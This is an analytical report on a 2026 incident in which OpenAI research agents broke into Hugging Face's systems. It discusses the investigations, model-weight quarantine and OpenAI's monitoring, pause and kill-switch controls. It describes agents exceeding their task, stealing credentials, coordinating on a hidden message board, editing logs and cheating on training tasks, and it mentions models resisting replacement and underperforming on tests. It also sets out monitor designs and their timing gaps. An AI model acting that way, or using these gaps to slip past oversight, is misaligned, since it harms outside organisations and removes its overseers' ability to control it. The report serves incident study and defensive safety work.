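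The case supports keeping a copy of the record that the agent cannot write to. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not hinder the investigators because OpenAI had recorded the transcripts by a separate route. METR found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier entries in that separate record by 13 July. However, a protected copy will still preserve a false report if an agent controls the machine that reports the results and falsifies them. To catch that, a lab needs to compare the copy with a second record made somewhere else, for example by the network equipment or by the service that received the agent's request.

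In July the agents' written reasoning helped investigators reconstruct what happened. The researchers found no attempt to falsify it, and agents often wrote openly that they were testing an alteration. METR is unsure why the agents left their reasoning unaltered, so a lab would be unwise to rely on the next model doing the same.

The copy of the message board was less protected than the transcripts. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the board, which in principle let them edit or delete its contents. METR considers a significant change unlikely, because the agents had little reason to make one and the attempts it saw had failed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check. If OpenAI had copied the board each day to storage the agents could not reach, the researchers could have compared the final version with one from 13 July.

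OpenAI mentions no copies of the machines it reimaged, so the evidence on their disks may be lost. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, may know what staff saved. METR could not have supplied the disk evidence, since its period ended six days before the takeover.

### Using AI to read the evidence

The three researchers could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Even at a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, the transcripts would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 working years. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand, but did not have time to use much of the output from several of the searches, including the final one on how agents evaded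 security checks.

METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large part of the data while preparing a figure, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors, and that METR has probably not caught every error. It also believes the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

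The choice of model for the analysis raises a harder problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking label. The analysis agent described this without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

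The number of messages on the board and the share traced to an author are easy to check. The finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans depends much more on the judgment of a model that may interpret other agents charitably. A model from another developer could have reviewed the transcripts too, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run an outside open model on its own machines.

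### The record on Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning when it began its own reconstruction. Its account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, which Hugging Face sorted into about 6,280 groups. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Like METR, it used AI agents to go through the log.

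Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The company recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox, a closed-off machine for running programs, which the attackers had used. This was apparently the sandbox that METR describes as the staging ground for the attack, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal rather than to Hugging Face or OpenAI. If the owner had wiped it on learning of the break-in, as many people would, Hugging Face would have had to work from its own servers' logs.

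The two reconstructions largely make up for each other's weaknesses. Hugging Face could establish when actions took place, and had pieced together much of the attack while OpenAI was still investigating its own part in it. The actions are also some evidence of how the agent behaved. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, is quoted in Fortune (2026) and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. METR's transcripts offer some support for this view. In them, one agent decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, although it kept using its stolen access.

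The two accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions. The researchers read what the agents wrote as they worked and concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers but were concerned that the grader would reject those answers. Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent", while METR counted roughly 700 agents.

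The two accounts suggest different ways to prevent a repeat. Locking up the solutions might have been enough if the agents were trying to get them, but it would not have been enough if they were trying to learn how the grader worked. In that case, telling them plainly might have helped more. OpenAI still describes the attack in its technical report as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation has better support because it comes from the reasoning of the agents that took part, but METR relied on a fallible AI reader to find most of the relevant passages.

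### What a root-cause investigation needs

The agents' goal does not explain why training had made them so willing to go outside their task to pursue it. In late July, METR published a proposal for investigating such questions, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The table compares the access METR asks for with the access the researchers had at OpenAI.

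| Access needed | What it helps to establish | What the researchers had |
|---|---|---|
| All the models involved, in a form investigators can run | Whether the behaviour recurs, and whether the agents would have gone further | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | What happened and in what order | A little over 90% of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
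| Interviews with staff | Context that the files lack | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred during training | None |
| For the most thorough inquiries, new training runs with parts of the data removed | Which training caused the behaviour | None |

The most serious gap is the lack of access to the research model. OpenAI told the researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts record what the agents did in only one set of circumstances. Without the model, nobody could test what they would have done in others, for example by putting them back in a sealed copy of the test, removing the message board and seeing whether they still looked for a way out.

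OpenAI has the training records, and its technical report describes a review of millions of past runs. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more over one of the training runs behind the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

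These figures are reasonable evidence that unsolvable tasks led agents to the board and that training had rewarded the habits they brought there. But they are correlations, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Some other change during the same weeks of training could have produced the same rise. Retraining a model without the suspect exercises would test the explanation directly, but it would be expensive. The training-data searches on METR's list would cost far less and would let an outsider check OpenAI's figures. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

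### The dispute over access

The terms on which METR worked are open to several objections. The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed on the questions, controlled the data and could remove any non-public information from the result. By leaving out 19 July, it kept outsiders away from the most alarming events on its own network. The visits were so short that the researchers had to rely on a model involved in the attack. An investigator who hopes to be given access again also has a reason to soften criticism.

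METR partly concedes the last point. It writes that it was aware its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions and thinks the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was going on and gave them more data when they asked.

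The redactions seem to have made the work harder for readers to check. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, on grounds of intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed METR's reasons for thinking that one calculation of the activity lost to resets, 7.5 per cent, was too high, so readers have to take the lower estimate on trust. METR does vouch that, except where it says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, and this assurance matters because METR could have withheld it.

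After the first visit, METR asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that the full data would take too long to assemble. In its second draft, submitted on 7 August, METR warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. Five days later OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited the researchers back to see a fuller set. METR's freedom to publish the weaknesses of its data probably gave OpenAI a reason to provide better data. But OpenAI did not have to do so, and if it had refused, the public would not have learned about the altered transcripts from METR.

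On balance, the terms limit the scope of METR's report more than its reliability. The researchers tested their data, published the test results and reported a finding that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. A voluntary inquiry like this is much better than a company's word alone, but it lets the company decide after each incident which questions anyone else may ask.

### Finding incidents months later

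The researchers at OpenAI knew which incident they were looking for, but some breaches come to light only when somebody goes back through old records. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July concerned breaches of three organisations in misconfigured tests that went back to April. Someone must still have had a record of an April breach to identify it in July, whether in the lab's stored transcripts or in the victims' logs.

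OpenAI's investigation shows more clearly how stored transcripts make this possible. Working backwards from July, OpenAI found that an agent first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April. It could also follow the reasoning of an agent that tried to reach the internet through the store on 8 May, after it could not download the documents it needed for a spreadsheet task. Neither event led to an investigation at the time. A lab that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had no transcript of either event by the July alert, and would have dated the agents' first use of the store about two months too late.

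## Whether to lock away or delete a dangerous model's weights

OpenAI kept the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but locked its weights by 23 July 2026. On 28 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI also moved the checkpoints of the model's family to restricted storage, removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and began rekeying the checkpoints.

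Rekeying means replacing the secret key that opens an encrypted file. Labs commonly encrypt a large file with one key, then encrypt that key with a second one stored in a separate service. Replacing the second key is quick, but anyone who has already obtained the first can still read the file. Replacing the first takes longer, because a machine has to decrypt the whole file and encrypt it again. OpenAI does not specify which kind of rekeying it began. It had good reason to replace keys, since agents had read many of its stored secrets on 19 July, but its account does not indicate that a key to the weights was among them. Neither kind of rekeying affects copies taken earlier, because the old key still opens an old encrypted copy and an unencrypted copy needs no key.

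### Finding every copy

The little-used checkpoint that staff shut down on 29 July had apparently stayed available for six days after OpenAI recorded the family as shut down. OpenAI does not explain how staff missed it. People looking for busy jobs can easily overlook a rarely used copy, and they will not see an idle file at all. An idle file does no harm by itself, but anyone with access can run it.

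To find exact copies, a lab can compute a fingerprint, a short number derived from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint whatever their names and locations. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses copies that someone has trained further or compressed to run on fewer processors. Distillation, in which engineers train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, is even harder to trace because the new model contains none of the old model's weights. It may still pick up the old model's behaviour. OpenAI has not defined the "derivative models" that it stopped on 25 July or disclosed how many there were. It now plans to run alignment tests on models used as teachers for distillation, so it evidently thinks distillation could pass on bad behaviour.

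A lab needs an inventory of its models that staff update whenever they create a new one. For each checkpoint, the inventory should list the model it came from, the models trained from it or on its outputs, its fingerprint, every storage location, the jobs that can load it and the people with access. Staff can then shut down a family of related models by working through the list. Without an inventory, they would have to search for copies and could not tell whether they had found them all.

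Deleting a model's weights, like locking them away, requires an inventory of every copy. If the lab overlooks one and deletes the rest, a thief could still take the remaining copy, and the lab's investigators would have no known copy to study.

### What investigators need the weights for

Investigators can answer some questions from stored transcripts, without the model. OpenAI has an "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks an agent's risky actions before they take effect. After the incident, OpenAI ran this system on recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Investigators need the weights to find out what the model would have done under different conditions.

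For example, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had a larger allowance for reasoning. Either could be the main cause, and they are hard to separate because an agent stuck on a hard task tends to keep reasoning. Investigators could test this by giving the model easy tasks with a large allowance and impossible tasks with a small one. If they had only the transcripts, they could study only the combinations OpenAI had already run.

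The weights also help investigators trace a habit to its origin in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI found in its stored transcripts that this kind of cheating rose over the training runs behind the incident. If the mix of tasks also changed during those runs, some of the rise could reflect the tasks. To check, investigators could give the same tasks to checkpoints from successive points in training and see when the cheating begins. They would need the whole series of checkpoints, so OpenAI made a good decision in isolating the family together, provided that it saved enough of them.

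A lab also needs the model to find out whether a repair works. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1 per cent of its original level. OpenAI does not identify the model it used, and a repair that works on one model may fail on another, particularly on one that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Outsiders would need the weights to check such a result, and METR's researchers could not run the research model.

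Investigators may not know at first which question matters most. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later saw that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Investigators of an ordinary break-in mostly need disks, logs and a list of stolen credentials, but the model itself is the main evidence of why it behaved as it did. If OpenAI had deleted the weights in the first week, it would have lost that evidence before it understood what it needed to explain.

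### Theft, insiders and later reactivation

The case for deleting the weights is that nobody can then steal them or restart the model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, a newsletter post, imagines a lab that discovers some time after releasing a model that it is extremely dangerous, for instance because it is good at designing biological weapons. He thinks this is plausible because tests before release miss things, and a capable enough model may deliberately underperform on them. If the danger is severe, he argues, keeping the weights may be "unacceptably reckless", since an outsider could steal them, or the model or "one of its cousins" could copy them out of the lab.

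Anyone who stole OpenAI's research model could run it without filters, as OpenAI did in its tests, and use hundreds of agents against a target. OpenAI could not recall the stolen model.

How much deletion reduces the risk of theft depends on what else the lab keeps. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also executed code on a Hugging Face server. A thief who could break into the restricted storage could probably also reach the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, which have to be on many machines to serve customers. Deleting one model greatly lowers the total risk of theft only if that model can do something the others cannot. Haggstrom's example meets this condition, but OpenAI's research model meets it less clearly, because it stood out more for its persistence than for any skill OpenAI has described as unique.

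Insiders are a harder problem, because somebody has to be able to open a quarantine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed them in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's ASL-3 security standard, for more capable models, did not aim to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had standing access to systems that handle weights or could request temporary access. These are the kind of people who could open a quarantine. Anthropic feared large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and reasoned that a flaw in the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That reasoning is weaker for a model that can hack, because one thief with enough computing power could do serious damage.

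A quarantine also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. OpenAI writes that it will decide separately for each workload whether to re-enable models, with restrictions on the environment, network and prompts, and with monitoring and review. It does not rule out bringing back the research model. A later team short of time might be tempted by a capable model the company has already paid to train, and underestimate the reasons for locking it away. Deletion only partly removes that temptation, because a lab that keeps the training data and code can train a similar model again, at considerable expense.

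### Leftover evidence in a live system

An incident can leave behind dangerous material besides a model's weights. On 19 July, agents used leftover material to regain control of OpenAI's package store. They ran on a model that had no known part in the attack on Hugging Face. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model, but had different post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour).

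The episode partly supports Haggstrom's worry about cousins. The second model continued a different model's work without being told to, although it did not copy any weights. Locking away the first model would not have prevented this, because everything the second one needed was in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Removing the accounts the earlier agents had created would not have been enough either, as long as the leftover material still worked.

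OpenAI's staff did not choose to leave the material there, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they knew about it. But responders sometimes leave an intruder's files in place deliberately, to see who comes back for them or to avoid disturbing evidence they have not finished examining. That is risky in a research environment where new agents start every hour and many search their surroundings. Responders should copy the material to storage that no agent can reach, remove the original, and cancel every credential in it. Investigators can then still use the copy to see what the agents had obtained, but the credentials no longer work. Nobody can cancel weights in this way, so they need much stronger protection for as long as they exist.

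The archive of transcripts needs similar care. It contains working attack methods and the agents' reasoning about them, and a lab that trains models on its own past runs could train the next model on those records by mistake. OpenAI plans to filter machine-generated training data more strictly for material that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. A simple addition would be for staff to mark incident records as barred from training when they first store them.

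### Anthropic's promises to keep weights and to delete them

Anthropic has published some commitments that favor keeping weights and others that favor deleting them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost first step. Storing weights costs much less than keeping models available to customers, an expense that grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

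Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the measures went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This was a routine retirement of an older model, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a dangerous one.

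Two of Anthropic's four reasons for preserving model weights have little to do with incidents: some users value particular old models, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The essay *Model weight preservation* argues that the commitment to preserve weights sets a good precedent, but that the case for it as a direct intervention is weaker than it first appears. The third reason, that researchers still have much to learn from past models, is stronger for a model that has done harm.

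The fourth reason is that models may behave dangerously to avoid replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when it had no other option. A promise of preservation might give such a model less reason to resist. By the same logic, a lab known for deleting models that misbehave could give later ones a reason to hide misbehaviour. Haggstrom rejects this reasoning, arguing that a lab should not have built a model if it must set its policies to avoid provoking it. That is a fair criticism of building the model, but a lab that already has one must still choose what to do with the weights. The better objection is that Anthropic offers no evidence that its promise changes how any model behaves.

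When Anthropic made this promise, it had also promised to delete weights in some circumstances. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, covered the case of a model that needed ASL-3 protections before Anthropic could provide them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures, such as storing the weights in a dedicated, isolated network. If no temporary measure was adequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights", though it expected to do so only rarely. This commitment applied when Anthropic could not adequately protect a capable model from theft, so it would not have covered a well-guarded model that had attacked another company.

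Both promises were in force for nearly four months, and the November 2025 announcement made no exception for a model that Anthropic could not secure. The conflict ended when version 3.0 replaced the old policy on 24 February 2026, without any public sign that Anthropic had faced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, has no provision for deleting weights.

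The deletion clause probably disappeared in the February rewrite, since the change log entries for later versions do not mention it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the protections required at each capability level. Deletion was the last resort if Anthropic could not provide them. The new policy relies mainly on published risk reports and goals, and on industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic can still delete a model that its preservation promise does not cover.

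Anthropic's promise might not have covered a model like OpenAI's research model. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, for internal research, which may not count as "significant internal use". The promise also doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, which investigators would need to trace a habit through training. A rule for incidents would have to cover both the model and its checkpoints, whether or not the lab had released the model.

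### Options between ordinary storage and deletion

A lab that wants to study a dangerous model can lower the risk of keeping it in several ways, most of which remain proposals.

| Option | What it helps against | Status by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, restricted storage | Casual access and theft of the files alone | OpenAI adopted it for the research model in July 2026 |
| Storage with no network connection | Remote theft, including by another model | Proposal; OpenAI has not disclosed whether its storage is offline |
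| A key split among several people | One dishonest or careless insider | Proposal for quarantined weights |
| Access for named studies only | Gradual return to ordinary use | Proposal for quarantined weights; Anthropic described temporary, justified access to weights in general in 2024 |
| A set date to review deletion | Weights kept out of habit | Proposal |

Offline storage keeps the weights on machines with no connection to any outside network. Researchers have to work on site, and staff must inspect whatever they carry in or out. This would stop remote intrusions like the one OpenAI's agents carried out, but it slows large experiments, and someone inside the room can still walk out with a disk. A reader commenting on Haggstrom's post suggested such a facility, where safety researchers could examine the model for a limited period before the lab permanently deleted it.

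If the lab splits the key, no single person can open the file. Suppose the key is a number. The lab draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each of five people one point on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the key. One person learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the lab uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use the same method with a form of arithmetic suited to computers.

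The lab also has to guard against losing the key, which would in effect delete the weights. If each share has an independent 5 per cent chance of going missing in a year (an invented figure), a key that needs any three of five shares has about a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming unrecoverable that year, compared with about 23 per cent for a key that needs all five. Splitting the key protects the weights only in storage. Once the holders have opened the file and loaded the model onto a machine, whoever controls that machine can copy the weights.

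Limiting access to named studies would deal with that moment. Researchers would apply with a question, a list of experiments and an end date, and the lab would destroy the working copy afterwards. The closest published plan is a non-binding one for weights in general, which Anthropic described in October 2024. It would end standing access and require a justification, approval by another employee and a hardware security device for each temporary grant. OpenAI went further in July by shutting out even its own researchers, but it has not announced any way for researchers to get access for a study. In August it listed tighter control of access to weights among its new safeguards, without giving details. While nobody can use the research model, OpenAI bears the risk of keeping it and gets almost none of the benefit.

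With a review date, somebody has to decide periodically whether the weights are still worth keeping. Let B be the value of the studies planned for the coming year, r the chance that someone steals or misuses the weights in that year, and H the resulting harm beyond what the same person could do with other available models. Keeping the weights for another year is worthwhile if B is greater than r × H. B usually falls as investigators finish their work. H also falls as newer models match the old one's abilities, so a model that was too dangerous to keep in its first year may be fairly safe to keep in its fifth. This is an argument against the commenter's fixed expiry date, which could require the lab to destroy the weights just as the risk of holding them had become small.

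If a review ends in deletion, encryption makes the job easier, because destroying every copy of the key makes every file encrypted with it unreadable, including files that nobody has found. Unencrypted copies remain readable, as do copies encrypted with an older key that someone still has.

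## OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule and its central stop system

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing its part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it expects staff to pause a research run if they receive a highest-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central service that can cut a job off from its model within 35 seconds. In July, OpenAI had taken more than five and a half hours after the alert to make the first stop.

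### From an alert to a pause

The rule first appeared in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a blog post about new safeguards. The process starts with automatic monitors, which check an agent's tool use and, where available, its written reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. When they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.

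The people paged may end the experiment at once. If they don't, they have 30 minutes to find out whether the alert is a false positive. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively" establish that the alert is false, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. If the research team thinks the alert is false but the security team is unsure, the question is still open, so on a natural reading they should pause.

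OpenAI uses the figure of 30 minutes for several other things, which are easy to confuse with this deadline.

| Time allowed | Starts when | Ends when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes between checks | A monitor finishes checking an agent's work | It checks again | OpenAI was moving towards this in late October 2026 |
| 30 minutes to notify staff | The monitoring system picks up concerning activity | Staff receive an alert | A goal since August |
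| 30 minutes to clear a severe alert | The teams receive the page | They show that it is false, or pause | Expected of staff since August |
| Up to 35 seconds to stop the model | Control Room receives the instruction | The job can get no more output | Announced in November |

If every step took its full time, an agent could continue for about an hour and a half after doing something serious. The steps can be much faster. When a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

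OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers that come before the human response. The first uses the least computing power and consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal computations. Next, another model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reads more of the record and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. For sensitive jobs, a last step compares the transcript with network logs before anyone receives an alert.

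Training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks these at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. The second check is well timed because the summary replaces text that would otherwise remain available to the agent and to anyone who later freezes it. For other work, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the probes miss the same behaviour in 100 independent episodes, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of them is over 99 per cent.

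The rule can only help with runs that OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI did not have these monitors running on the July evaluations. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever anyone used its next model, Astra, with tools. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It monitored most of this work for models less capable than Astra but more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

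OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Training also uses compute to adjust the weights, so monitoring adds less than 20 per cent to the total compute for a training run.

### What to do with a doubtful alarm

Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas before they could let it continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference this makes.

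As with the alert of 27 June, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is true, multiplied by the damage a pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of pausing. For example, if pausing an evaluation costs $20,000 in idle processors and staff time, and would prevent a further $4 million of damage in a real escape, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a true alarm is above 0.5 per cent.

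After half an hour, the responders put the chance that the alarm is true at 5 per cent. The expected damage from carrying on is $200,000, ten times the cost of a pause. Under OpenAI's rule they would pause because they have not shown that the alarm is false, whereas a lab that waits for proof of danger would let the run continue.

The gap grows over a year of such alarms. Suppose there are 100, of which 5 are true. Within half an hour, staff clear 60 of the false ones and confirm 2 of the true ones, leaving 38 unresolved, 3 of them true. Pausing all 38 runs would cost $760,000, while letting them all continue would cause $12 million in damage.

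The rule can also require a pause that the formula would not justify. If pausing a huge training run would cost $1 million, the same 5 per cent chance of $4 million in damage is not enough to justify it. OpenAI has announced no exception for expensive runs. One defence of the strict rule is that responders can't estimate the damage well in half an hour, and people who want the run to finish may guess low. The best argument against it is that repeated, costly false pauses would teach staff to clear alerts on thin evidence while appearing to outsiders to follow the rule.

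OpenAI's August post does not define "false positive", and the rule's effect depends heavily on the definition. If an alert is false whenever the activity is part of an authorised test, the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June could have cleared their alert too. If it is false only when no agent has crossed a boundary, they would have had to pause the evaluation.

The monitors also have to classify an alert as severe before the deadline applies. OpenAI promised in its technical report to set out which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. Its examples include trying to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. For training runs, it plans thresholds for three responses: containing the behaviour immediately, correcting it during the run, or correcting it before the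 next run. An improvised message board would count as unauthorised coordination, but OpenAI has not said which of these responses would apply. If staff only had to correct the behaviour before the next run, the agents could keep using the board until the current run ended.

### The half hour before the pause

The August rule lets the agent keep working while people investigate, and an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38. By 05:04 they had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. If responders had been paged at 04:38 and taken the full 30 minutes, they would have paused the run after the credentials were posted.

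The alternative is to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI had already described such a system for models that work for long periods on a user's behalf. A monitor tracks all of the agent's work and can pause the session if the agent seems to be getting round a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and resumes the session if it was a false alarm.

Suppose a half-hour pause costs $2,000. Pausing at all 100 alarms in the same invented example would cost $200,000 a year. Only 5 of those alarms are true, so this is worthwhile if a real incident does more than $40,000 of damage in its first half hour. An agent that is breaking into another company seems likely to do more damage than that.

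The case for pausing first is weaker in training, because a single run may involve thousands of agents and stopping all of them whenever a monitor flags one would be expensive. A lab could limit the expense by pausing only the flagged agent, or by pausing first only when an agent appears to have left its sandbox. The second option would reserve the quickest stops for cases that put outsiders at risk.

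### How Control Room stops a job

Once someone has decided to stop a job, the order has to work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service connected to every research workload that uses inference, from training and evaluation to data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case and receives an identifier.
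2. Whenever the code wants output from a model, it sends the identifier with its request to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If it may, the engine runs the model and returns the output.
5. If a person or a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

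*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers write their own job code and often change it. A stop button in that code would have to work in every version, whereas there are fewer inference engines and they are more alike. The control should also work against agents that have taken over the machine beneath their container, as some did in July, because the inference engine normally runs on a different machine.

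The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching, in which the system briefly reuses a recent permission to cope with the number of requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company as saying it is working to cut the delay to zero. At a hypothetical 100 tokens a second, an agent could write about 2,600 more words in 35 seconds, enough for several commands. But shortening the delay would help less than shortening the half hour allowed for the decision, which is about fifty times as long.

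If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. At launch this applied only to research on the most advanced models, known as frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A fault in one service can therefore halt all the research that depends on it. Even a service that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would be down for almost nine hours a year. Failing closed is still better for a stop control, because otherwise an outage would leave staff unable to stop anything.

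Control Room also gives OpenAI a list of its jobs. The list would have helped staff find the checkpoint they missed in July, because any request for output from that checkpoint should now carry a job's identifier. The Insider adds that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. The list does not replace an inventory of stored weights, because weights that are not in use receive no requests to trace.

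The link to a safety case lets responders compare an agent's behaviour with the grounds on which its job was approved. A safety case for a hacking test might rest on the claim that the agents cannot communicate with each other. If a monitor finds a message board, staff know that one of the grounds for approving the job has failed, even if the agents have done no harm. They also have reason to check every other job approved on the same grounds. OpenAI has published initial guidelines for safety cases in training. According to its index, *Research and releases*, they cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

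Stopping jobs one at a time would have been slow in July, when about 700 agents from multiple runs took part in the attack. In August, OpenAI promised to build tools that could halt evaluations by type of job, agent or test. The accounts of Control Room describe stopping jobs by identifier, and it is unclear from them whether one order can stop a whole group.

### What continues after a stop

Control Room stops the model's output but leaves the job's code running. Unlike killing the process, this keeps the agent's memory and files available for a snapshot.

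The evidence may not last long, though. When its requests are refused, a program may keep trying, or it may report an error and exit, after which the system may delete its container automatically. Code that is still running can also overwrite files. Neither Raj nor ETV Bharat mentions a snapshot as part of the stop. OpenAI could preserve the evidence by having each stop order also suspend the job's containers and copy their memory.

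The system could also supply the timestamps that METR's researchers lacked. If the inference engines log the time and job identifier of every request, investigators can put agents' actions in order without relying on anything stored in a container. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it keeps such logs or for how long.

The stop does much less about actions already under way. Commands can run to completion, programs on outside machines keep working, and other agents, whose jobs have different identifiers, can still use stolen credentials. Responders have to contain these by other means, but the stopped agent can no longer respond to what they do.

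### When nobody answers the page

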